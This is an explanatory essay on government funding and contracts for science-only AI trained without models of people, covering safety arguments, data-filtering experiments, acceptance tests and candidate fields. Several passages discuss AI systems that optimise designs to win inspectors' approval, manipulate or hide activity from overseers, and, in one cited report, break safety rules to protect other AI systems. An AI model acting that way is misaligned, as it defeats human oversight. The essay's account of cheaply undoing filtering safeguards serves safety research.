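# Public funding and procurement of AI restricted to science

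## What science-only AI is and why a government might have to pay for it

Domain-restricted scientific AI is AI whose developers limit its training and use to science, engineering or mathematics, and deliberately leave out information about people. Such a system might be trained on crystal structures, proofs and fluid simulations, but not on novels, news stories or chat logs. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and other media and do many different jobs, many of which involve dealing with people. Small scientific models are already common. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the joint structure of proteins, DNA and small molecules. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a much more ambitious system that would have broad and powerful scientific abilities but as little information about people as possible.

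Science-only AI is meant to exclude human models, meaning whatever an AI system has learned that lets it predict or imitate how people think, judge or behave. A general-purpose system learns human models from text. It learns more of them when developers train it on people's ratings of its answers, because predicting what raters like helps it get high ratings.

An early version of the proposal appears in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend). The "genie" is an AI that understands material objects and technology very well but may model minds only in a few approved, limited ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes something different despite its similar name, "Scientist AI", which has no goals of its own and only answers questions, giving probabilities. That proposal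 restricts the AI's agency but not its subject matter. A government could fund either or combine them, but the contracts would look quite different.

### The case for leaving people out

The fullest argument comes from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine engineers who want an advanced AI system to design the mass transit network for a new city. Because the engineers are not certain the system is safe, they first run it in isolation on data for a made-up city, then on data for some stranger made-up cities. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the engineers should then go ahead with the real city.

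Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI system's transport designs more readily if the system had no model of humans. A system that knows about transport but nothing about its inspectors has few ways to make a bad design look good, so a design's looking good is decent evidence that it is good. If the system has also learned what inspectors approve of, it may have optimised its designs for approval. The inspectors' approval is then no longer an independent check on the designs, and it is the only check they have.

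Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90 percent of the good ones. If they also approve 10 percent of the bad ones, then 90 percent of the approved designs are good. If the system has learned to produce designs that please the inspectors, and they approve 80 percent of the bad ones, only 53 percent of the approved designs are good, even though the inspectors did the same work.

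Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. Over many rounds of rejecting designs and repairing the system, engineers will select for versions that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts once per repair instead of throughout the system's optimisation.

Their second argument is about bugs. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in an objective about solving puzzles, the result is probably a useless machine. The same mistake in a detailed account of what people value would produce a machine that works against those values, with detailed information about how to do so. Whatever the chance of a catastrophic bug, the very worst outcomes seem to require information about people.

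The third is that modelling people is very close to manipulating them. An AI with a good psychological model of its overseers can much more easily hide activity from them or persuade them. Garrabrant has since relied mostly on a related point about inspection. Garrabrant thinks that after a couple of decades of work, inspectors could perhaps tell a system that is reasoning about physics from one that is reasoning about people, but sees no hope of telling a very capable system that models people honestly from one that models them in order to manipulate them. For a public funder, this is probably the most useful version of the argument, because an auditor might one day be able to check whether a system follows a rule against reasoning about people.

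All of this is argument rather than experiment. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that training on human-written text may teach models to imitate human drives, which could explain observed cases where AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. Testing this hypothesis properly would require a model of similar ability that had never learned from human text.

### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) sets out a training plan based on this argument, called STEM AI. Evan Hubinger was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Under the plan, developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which are methods for reading a model's internal workings, to check that it is not reasoning about anything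 outside those problems.

One of Hubinger's objections to the plan is that confining the system to STEM problems could massively limit its usefulness. But solving problems such as protein folding could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, along with cures for major diseases, so a buyer who wants those things may not mind the limit.

A more technical worry is that a model that considers only its sandbox can still build other models, which may consider things outside it. For example, a system looking for better ways to search for drugs might build its own learning program, and the original restriction would not carry over to that program. Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or they could ensure that every such search optimizes only for the immediate answer. They would have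 to verify either condition by inspecting the model's internals, which again depends on the transparency tools.

The last objection, and the most awkward for a government, is that STEM AI cannot help with alignment research, because aligning an AI with people means reasoning about people. It is the only one of Hubinger's 11 proposals with this defect. A successful STEM AI could therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without making that AI any more likely to be safe. A government would find that harder to justify funding than a product with limited commercial use. It could fund alignment work separately, using other AI systems, but safety would then depend partly on systems that do model people.

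### What the restriction gives up

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, debated this with Garrabrant in 2021. Shah accepts that a system that never learned much about people is less likely to trick them, but he objects that a strict ban on human models also rules out most human oversight of how the system reasons. People can give an AI system feedback on its results (the bridge stood up) or on its reasoning (this step was sound, that one was a cheat). Feedback on reasoning contains a lot of information about the people who give it, and a system will learn about them in order to satisfy them. Without that feedback, the system would find its own way of reasoning by trial and error, rewarded only for results, and that way could be very strange.

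Garrabrant mostly agreed that this is a real danger, but thought it was a different kind of danger from manipulation and that researchers should work on both while neither has a good solution. Shah thought a plan built on human oversight was more than a hundred times more likely to work. The disagreement depends on how much one trusts oversight. Someone who expects inspectors to catch a manipulative system will not want to give up feedback on reasoning, but anyone who expects inspectors to fail would lose little by doing so.

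Shah nevertheless favours steering AI towards tasks that need little modelling of humans, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. Public money can do that even without a perfect ban.

Restricting AI to science may also reduce risk only up to some level of ability, and nobody knows what that level is. Shah finds STEM AI less risky than the alternatives for systems somewhat smarter than people, but much scarier for systems far beyond that, because a system with goals could seek resources, notice that people control them, and learn about people quickly. MIRI is far more pessimistic than Shah about AI in general but reaches a similar conclusion. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes the facts of medicine as "shadows cast by a larger world" and says that an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually start to infer the rest of that world.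 MIRI thinks a narrow system might yield cures before the first warning signs appeared, but it would want to stop at the first sign and would prefer that nobody try.

### Why private buyers may not pay

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the Arbital entry that it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted the safety gain, arguing that if a system becomes dangerous the moment it starts thinking about people, something deeper is already wrong with it. The figures on AI use mostly support his first point, a prediction about what buyers will accept.

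A 2025 study summarised in *What ChatGPT Users Want* found that guidance made up 28.3 percent of ChatGPT conversations, writing 28.1 percent and information-seeking 21.3 percent. Users send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports about 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from roughly 1.3 million users. That is about one message in 2,000. Science's share of revenue could differ, because a chemist's question may be worth much more than a request for a recipe.

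Anthropic (2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30 percent of the use of its model Claude, and much of that work has little to do with human psychology. But programmers, like scientists, still explain what they want in ordinary language and expect the model to work out what they meant. According to OpenAI, leading research systems in chemistry and biology use a general-purpose language model to plan the work and specialised models to make the predictions. A science-only system would make the predictions and leave the planning to people, or to a planner not trained on human text.

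Developers have a financial reason to focus on areas other than science. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that the US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research and development (R&D), and that most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the firm that pays for it. AI companies will therefore earn more by automating ordinary office work than by assisting biologists.

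Economists have tried to measure how much of the benefit escapes. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in US business since the Second World War captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, work out the return to society as a whole with a short formula:

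ρ = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here ρ is the benefit per dollar spent, g is the yearly productivity growth from innovation, r is the discount rate (how much less a dollar is worth if it comes a year later), and x / y is the share of national income spent on innovation. The formula assumes that one year's research raises productivity permanently, so its value is g in every later year, or g / r in today's money. With US figures of 1.8 percent for g and 2.7 percent for x / y, a discount rate of 5 percent gives about 13 dollars of benefit per dollar of R&D.

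That baseline generously credits R&D with all growth in income per person, whereas Epoch AI credits it with only about 0.4 percentage points a year. Using 0.4 in the same formula lowers the estimated return to about 3 dollars for each dollar spent. That is still a good investment for a country, but a poor one for a firm that keeps only a few cents of each dollar of benefit. Jones and Summers calculate an average return, while a government deciding on a new programme needs to know the return on the next dollar. Firms also sometimes spend more on innovation than is good for society, when a new product mainly takes customers from a rival.

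The standard public-goods argument supports subsidising science, but it does not by itself justify science-only AI, because a government could spend the same money on general-purpose models for scientists, and companies already do some of this themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 to outside research. The company also offers GPT-Rosalind, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Starts Offering a Biology-Tuned LLM* describes as a language model for common biology workflows. The model is tuned for biology but not restricted to it.

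The case for the restriction also depends on a second public good, safety. A laboratory that buys a restricted model bears all the disadvantages of its limits, while any reduction in the risk of disaster benefits everybody, including those who bought unrestricted models, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it. This argument is only as strong as the safety case behind it, so a reader who agrees with Shah should want the state to fund AI for science but be much less strict about what the models learn.

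Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues for controllable AI tools instead of human-level general AI. It calls for a national investment in AI for science, run jointly by the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

### Push funding, pull funding and the order of decisions

A government can pay for such a system before or after it works. Push funding, such as grants and laboratory budgets, is paid before anyone knows the result. The public carries the risk of failure, but officials can inspect the data and training as the work goes on. Pull funding is paid only on delivery. Examples are a prize or an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist. The developer carries the risk and has to trust that the government will still pay years later. If the government offers pull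 funding for a better battery material, a developer can find one with a general-purpose model and collect the money, unless the terms also require the developer to deliver a restricted system.

A public funder makes its decisions in roughly this order. It first has to specify what the system may not learn, in terms a contractor can follow and an auditor can check. This is hard because scientific data contain hidden traces of the people who produced them. The restriction determines which scientific problems the system can work on, and those problems determine how large a model the government needs and what it will cost. The government can sensibly choose between building the system and buying it only once it knows these things. Building requires computers and an institution to run them, which could be a set of national laboratories (as in the US Genesis Mission), an international centre, or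 a small team with a fixed term. Buying requires a payment scheme that rewards the right result. Most of the customers are in work that deals with people, so someone has to keep the programme from drifting into that work for as long as it lasts.

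## Writing the restriction into a funding call or contract

Officials can limit how an AI system learns about people, then test it for traces of that knowledge. A contract clause forbidding the system "to have a human model" would not be useful, because nobody can open a finished model and measure how much it knows about people. Officials can set limits in five places: the training data, the training objective (what the developer rewards the model for), the inputs and outputs, the tools the system can reach, and the uses the licence allows. Most of these limits have to be set before training starts. Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that a project should decide early whether to model people, since it should do so either very well or not at all.

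### Which systems learn most about people

Scientific AI models differ a lot in how much they learn about people, and the best guide is where their training data come from. A physics model trained on simulated events probably learns least, because the simulator works from known equations and people influence the data only through choices such as which events to simulate. Genome and protein models come next. Their data are products of evolution, although biologists chose what to sequence. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a genome model trained on DNA that included human genomes. The model learned some information about human bodies, but it was not trained on text.

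Formal proof systems write proofs that a computer can check. Those that learn from libraries written by mathematicians contain slightly more information about people, because the libraries record which theorems people found interesting and how they like to argue. A prover built on a general-purpose language model contains about as much information about people as that model does. Models trained on scientific papers contain considerably more than genome models, and agents built on general-purpose models contain the most. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) list agents and AI self-improvement among the teams building models for the Genesis Mission, the department's AI-for-science programme, so the current US effort includes the least restricted kind of system.

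Data that look free of people can still contain hidden human models. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers what people want from how they have left their surroundings. An unbroken vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been walking around it. A database of chemical reactions contains similar information about people, because chemists chose which reactions to try and mostly published the ones that worked.

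Papers carry stronger traces. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a language model only the title and abstract of a paper and asked which of five researchers in the field had written it. The model ranked the right person first 42 percent of the time. Twenty graduate researchers managed 11 percent, oddly below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Deleting authors' names therefore leaves much of the information that identifies them. The model needed to know the candidates' earlier work, so a system trained only on anonymous papers couldn't name their authors. But it could still learn what persuades scientists, because nearly every journal article in its training data passed peer review. That knowledge would make human inspection of its results less reliable.

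### What each limit can do

A limit on training data works best as a list of what the contractor may use. A list of what to remove is much harder to apply, because filtering out everything that reveals how people think would leave little of the web. Approved simulators, sequence databases and proof libraries are easier to audit, provided the buyer has a right to inspect them. Companies seldom volunteer such access. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, of the research group EleutherAI, calling the big AI companies "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models.

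The data clause fails if the contractor starts from a model that somebody else trained, so it must also cover the starting weights (the numbers a model has learned). It must cover data generated by other models too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. As the title suggests, the effect may come from LoRA, a training method that takes little compute. But a contractor can easily disclose which models produced its data, so the clause is still worth including.

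The objective clause bans scores that come from people or from models that imitate people's judgement. The contractor may still score the model against simulator records, proof checker results or laboratory measurements. To check compliance, the buyer reads the training code and reruns a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the model. The clause is weak on its own because a model trained to predict the next word of a paper satisfies it, since nobody rates anything, but still learns how scientists argue. Engineers also reintroduce human approval whenever they discard a version they dislike, so the contractor should have to log the versions it rejects.

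Limits on inputs and outputs can confine a model to fixed arrays of numbers. The buyer tests them by sending the model text and malformed files and checking that it rejects both. These limits work well for a model that never learned language, but if the model did learn language, they may only hide what it learned. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) studies safety training that stops language models from claiming to have feelings, and concludes that such claims are separable from theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. A model can therefore stop making these claims and still be good at theory of mind.

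The tools clause excludes web search, email and other AI models, because a system with these tools can look up what its developers left out of its training. The buyer can test compliance by running the system on an isolated machine and requiring full performance there. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text without weapons-related biology, and the models still answered questions about it well when given a passage containing the answer. The restriction can also fail if a customer connects the restricted model to a general-purpose agent, so the contract has to define whether "the system" means the model alone or everything attached to it.

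Licence terms can forbid marketing, surveillance and further training on data about people. Auditors can check usage logs and customer lists. These terms don't change what the model has learned, and somebody has to enforce them for as long as anyone uses it. Enforcement is nearly impossible once the weights are public.

### Experiments on filtering training data

Researchers have mostly tested data filtering on dangerous knowledge rather than knowledge of people, but their results show how well it works and how long its effects last.

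O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the main training set. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could restore them. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1 percent. On the filtered subject, the models scored no better than chance when each answer was presented without the alternatives. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

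The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that anyone with suitable data could undo the safeguard for less than $100.

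Other filters have removed less. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) describes a filter that cut a model's accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Adding the classifier that had done best on artificial test documents made the filter worse on real ones. A buyer should judge a filter by what the finished model can do and largely ignore the contractor's accuracy figures for it.

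In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce models that know biology but not medicine. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, ended up as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of only about 30. Performance on biology, the neighbouring subject, fell slightly. Rathi and Radford also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray phrases in English documents. A model trained on a science corpus could likewise learn about people from stray remarks.

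The tests run on Evo 2 are a good template for an acceptance test. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, out of the training data. They then checked that the model predicted such sequences badly, and that its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked in the laboratory. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) later restored part of the missing ability by further training a smaller version of Evo 2. Restoring it was harder when the new data were only distantly related to the test cases. They also found useful information inside the model without any retraining, so a bad score on outputs does not prove that the knowledge is absent.

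Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect more cleanly by training pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins and one without. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, which an average score would hide. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model. This took less than half a percent of the computing used in the model's original training, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

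Restoring the knowledge probably took so little compute because the models had already learned a lot about closely related proteins. A collider model has learned nothing close to human behaviour, so teaching it about people should take nearly as much compute as training a new model. A model trained on papers has already learned the language and much of the reasoning, so I expect its restriction to be far easier to undo. None of these experiments tested that comparison directly.

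Developers could instead put the unwanted knowledge in a part of the model that they can delete. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that did about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The contract would have to address the risk that the contractor might keep a copy with that part still attached. Anthropic also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Understanding people and using language well seem likely to be among them.

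### Testing for knowledge of people

A buyer can test systems that handle language with the false-belief task from psychology. For example, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, someone moves the book to a basket, and the reader has to say where John will look. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 such passages to 41 openly available language models. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model scored 74.5 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for people, and larger models generally did better.

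If used as an acceptance test, this would have passed the other 27 models, all of which had learned from human writing. A high score is good evidence that the restriction has failed, but a low score is very little evidence that it has worked. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) describes StorySim, a program that partly improves on this by writing new stories for each test, so a contractor cannot train on the questions. Some of its questions cover physical events in the stories, which shows whether the system could follow the stories at all. Buyers should also screen out questions that a model can guess. On the four-choice weapons test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent.

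### Which legal agreement to use

These terms need an agreement that lets officials inspect the work, refuse payment and restrict later use. A US grant is a poor fit because it supports the recipient's own project, usually reimburses costs, and leaves the agency mostly uninvolved. A cooperative agreement is similar but gives officials a substantial role, so they could approve the dataset before training begins. A procurement contract lets the government buy something for its own use and reject a delivery that doesn't meet the specification. This suits acceptance tests well, but officials must write the specification before anyone knows what is achievable.

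An "other transaction" is a US agreement that falls outside all of those categories. It lets the department negotiate terms that the standard forms may not allow, such as broad government rights over new inventions (Wagner, *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). The department can either pay fixed prices for milestones or reimburse costs much as a grant does (Inside Government Contracts, *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Milestone payments are better for enforcing a restriction because the contractor has to pass the test before it gets the money.

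The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) already contains most of the terms the restriction would need. The department pays only for milestones it has accepted, holds a go/no-go review after six months, and can end the agreement if the contractor misses a deadline. The contractor gives a continuing warranty that its data and AI products do not infringe anyone's intellectual property, and a warranty about human data could use the same form. The six-month review would be a good time to approve the dataset.

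The template's opening article gives the purpose as developing and deploying "self-improving AI models", and the main articles override the appendix that sets out the milestones. If officials put the restriction only in the milestones, a contractor could argue that the purpose clause overrides it. The restriction belongs in the main articles, and the purpose clause needs rewriting.

Companies must pay at least 20 percent of the cost of research and 50 percent of the cost of demonstration or commercial work. A company that has paid half will want to sell the result widely, so a government that wants tight limits on use should probably waive some of that share.

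The contract for running a national laboratory can also pass a restriction on to the laboratory's partners. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, for example, prescribes the data terms that go into the US particle physics laboratory's agreements with its partners. By adding a restriction to those terms once, the Department of Energy could apply it to every partner.

In Europe, pre-commercial procurement lets public buyers pay several suppliers to develop competing solutions in stages, dropping some after each stage. This structure suits a series of acceptance tests. But suppliers normally keep the intellectual property, so the contract has to state any limits on use. Buying the finished product at scale requires a separate procurement.

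### A specification for a collider model

Suppose a government wants a model that takes readings from a particle detector and identifies the particles that produced them. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, plans to train such a model with the AI company Mistral on billions of simulated collisions. A short specification might have the seven clauses below. The last column shows what happens when officials use the same clauses in a contract for a chemistry assistant that reads papers, answers questions in English and suggests experiments.

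| Clause | Acceptance test for the collider model | Result for the chemistry assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data come only from named simulators | Regenerate 50,000 random events from their stored settings and compare | Breaks: it needs papers, which nobody can regenerate |
| Training starts from random weights | Rerun the first stretch of training and compare it with the saved record | Breaks in practice: developers would start from a general-purpose model |
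| The only score is error against the simulator's record | Read the code and rerun a later stretch | Breaks for advice, which chemists have to judge; holds for measured yields |
| Inputs and outputs are fixed arrays of numbers | Send text and malformed files, which the model must refuse | Breaks: users write in English |
| No network and no other AI models | Repeat the performance test on an isolated machine | Breaks if it searches the literature |
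| Use only in particle physics, with no training on data about people | Audit usage logs and customers | Can be reworded for chemistry, but users can ask about anything |
| At least as accurate as existing software | Score it on events the buyer simulates after delivery | Needs new laboratory experiments |

The sample of 50,000 events can catch quite small breaches. If one record in 10,000 came from somewhere else, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.9999 to the power of 50,000, or about 0.7 percent. The sample checks only the dataset the contractor handed over, so rerunning parts of the training helps to show that the contractor actually used that dataset. The last clause is needed because a model that does nothing would satisfy most of the other clauses.

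CERN also wants its model to evaluate future detector designs. For this use, the contract should require the model to score designs by their simulated physics performance and never by a review committee's preferences, which would otherwise become part of the training.

The chemistry contract is best split in two. One part would cover a model that predicts yields from molecular structures and reaction conditions. Most of the collider clauses would apply to this part, with laboratory records in place of simulations. The buyer could not use the regeneration test and would have to check a sample of records against the original instrument files or repeat some of the reactions. The other part would cover the English-language assistant as an ordinary general-purpose product, which the government should not describe as restricted.

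## Choosing scientific problems that a restricted model can solve

The restriction suits the collider model but mostly breaks the chemistry assistant because they address different kinds of problems. A government that wants a restricted model should therefore choose a problem for which instruments or simulators supply plenty of data and a computer or a cheap experiment can check the answers. The answers should also be useful even if the model has no information about what people want.

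Data matter more for a restricted model than for a general-purpose one, which can partly make up for scarce measurements with what it has learned from the scientific literature on the subject.

The cost of checking a model's proposals determines how accurate the model has to be. If a fraction p of the proposals work, the buyer has to test an average of 1/p of them for each success, or 20 if 5 percent work. Twenty runs of a proof checker cost almost nothing, but 20 clinical trials would exhaust most research budgets. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) similarly contrasts mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate ideas without a laboratory, with biology, where they usually can't. Automation may narrow the gap. In that project, an automated laboratory directed by GPT-5 cut the cost of producing proteins by 40 percent.

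The third test rules out Kumar and Garrabrant's transit network, because a good network depends on where people want to go and how long they will wait. A model that predicts how a car crumples in a crash passes the test, although people still have to decide how much crumpling is acceptable.

### How five sciences do on the tests

| Science | Data | Checking | Useful without knowing what people want? |
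|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | Simulators can produce billions of labelled collisions | Compare with the simulator's record | Yes |
| Genomics | Trillions of letters of DNA | Cheap for microbes, slow for human disease | Mostly, though doctors decide what counts as disease |
| Materials | Many simulated crystals, fewer measured ones | Simulation estimates stability, but chemists have to make the material | Yes, once a buyer names the property |
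| Fusion control | Many simulated plasmas, few real ones | Cheap in a simulator, expensive on a reactor | Yes, once engineers set the target |
| Formal mathematics | Libraries of proofs, plus any the system finds itself | A proof checker does it automatically | Mostly, though people decide which theorems matter |

Weather forecasting also does well on all three, and public agencies already use AI for it.

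In materials science, the weak point is checking predictions. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) used AI and quantum-mechanical simulation to find about 380,000 new crystals that should be stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them. A simulation can show that a crystal would be stable, but researchers still have to find a way to make it.

Fusion controllers adjust the magnets that hold a hot plasma in place. Degrave and colleagues trained one in a simulator and then ran it successfully on a real machine in Switzerland (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). Sudden instabilities are harder to simulate than the plasma's shape, and studying them on a real reactor risks damaging it.

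### CERN and Mistral's Large Physics Model

Particle physics does best on the tests, and it already has a candidate project. On 15 October 2026, CERN and Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop a "Large Physics Model", which CERN calls the first foundation model for collider physics. Its training data will include billions of simulated proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator. The model is meant to identify particles, reconstruct whole collisions, flag unexpected signals and evaluate detector designs.

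A simulator starts with known particles and calculates the signals they would leave in a detector. Physicists have the harder task of working out which particles left the signals, and currently use a chain of specialised algorithms. Given enough simulated examples, a single model could learn to do the work of the whole chain. CERN already stores about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of LHC data, and it expects an upgrade to increase the number of collisions tenfold from around 2030.

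Some of the model's four tasks are easier to check than others. Testers can compare the model's reconstructions and identifications with the right answers from the simulator. Nobody knows what undiscovered physics looks like, so testers can only hide invented signals in the data and see whether the model flags them. Real detectors also differ from simulated ones, so physicists would have to test the model on real collisions that produce well-understood particles.

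Neither CERN nor Mistral has given a budget or a timeline for their partnership, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026). A plan listed in CERN (2025), probably for a much smaller project, gives some idea of the minimum resources needed. Building a foundation model for CMS, one of the LHC's detectors, would take three years, three doctoral students, two fellows and 10 to 100 high-end AI chips for at least six months a year.

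The name "large physics model" does not guarantee any restriction, so a public funder would still need the contract clauses. *Large physics models*, an earlier paper, uses the term for systems that may be built on language models. CERN and Mistral also say their work could later serve other sciences.

Some narrow models already have commercial customers. Mistral offers an early preview of Crash Dynamics, which predicts within seconds how a vehicle's structure deforms in a frontal impact. Mistral says that ten large industrial companies chose it as an engineering partner in 2026. *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company bought a physics AI start-up the same year. Public money adds less where manufacturers will pay anyway, so a government should probably favour problems like collider reconstruction, which have few private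 buyers.

### What Evo 2 and other narrow models have achieved

Evo 2 is the best example so far of a large model trained on data from a single science. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) says that developers trained Evo 2 on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) from over 128,000 genomes. They used more than 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for several months. The model can process up to a million nucleotides at once.

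Researchers judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the normal and mutated sequences. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a large drop in probability suggests that the mutation is harmful. Brixi and colleagues found that this works without further training on the task. Evo 2 was over 90 percent accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones in BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer.

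A restricted model can also design DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that, after further training on thousands of similar genomes of phages (viruses that infect bacteria), the model produced 285 phage designs for testing. Of these, 16 multiplied and slowed the growth of the intended bacteria. That is about 18 tests per success, which is practical for phages because they can be grown in a dish. In a harder experiment, researchers wanted stretches of DNA that would be more accessible in one human cell line than in another. Only 4 of 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference.

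Bacterial genes with related functions tend to be neighbours, so researchers designed new genes by giving the earlier Evo model the surrounding DNA and having it fill in the gene. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* reports that between 17 and 50 percent of the designs worked.

A broad scientific model can perform worse than a narrower one. *Beyond the Black Box* compares methods for predicting which mutations in ACVRL1, a gene linked to a bleeding disorder, cause disease. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful mutation above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 39 mutations that all the methods could assess, the smaller version of Evo 2 scored 0.708, while AlphaMissense, which specialises in mutations that change proteins, scored 0.935. The sample is small, with only 11 apparently harmless mutations, but the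 gap is large.

Specialised protein models have also done well in laboratory tests. Biohub, a biology research organisation, used its model ESMFold2 to design small proteins meant to bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology. Between 36 and 88 percent of the designs bound, depending on the target.

### What general-purpose models have achieved

The strongest evidence against restricted models comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof, which a computer checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge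 of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean.

Neither result shows how a prover trained only on formal proofs would have done with the same computing power. But a government that wanted new theorems in 2026 would have had little reason to buy a restricted prover.

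Mathematics is also the field where the restriction adds the least safety. The checker rejects a false proof, however persuasive, so a system gains little from knowing what mathematicians find convincing. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted. For example, OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force on the fluid, and Buckmaster and Alpöge later proved a version without one.

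Restricted models work best where results can be checked easily and completely, but the safety argument for them is strongest where people have to judge the results. The buyer's best candidates may be fields in between, such as genomics and materials, where automatic checks are good enough for training but not for approving the final product.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) bound. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design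 model. The two figures come from separate experiments, and success depends heavily on the target. Eighteen of OpenAI's 35 successes were against a single target and only one was against another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary.

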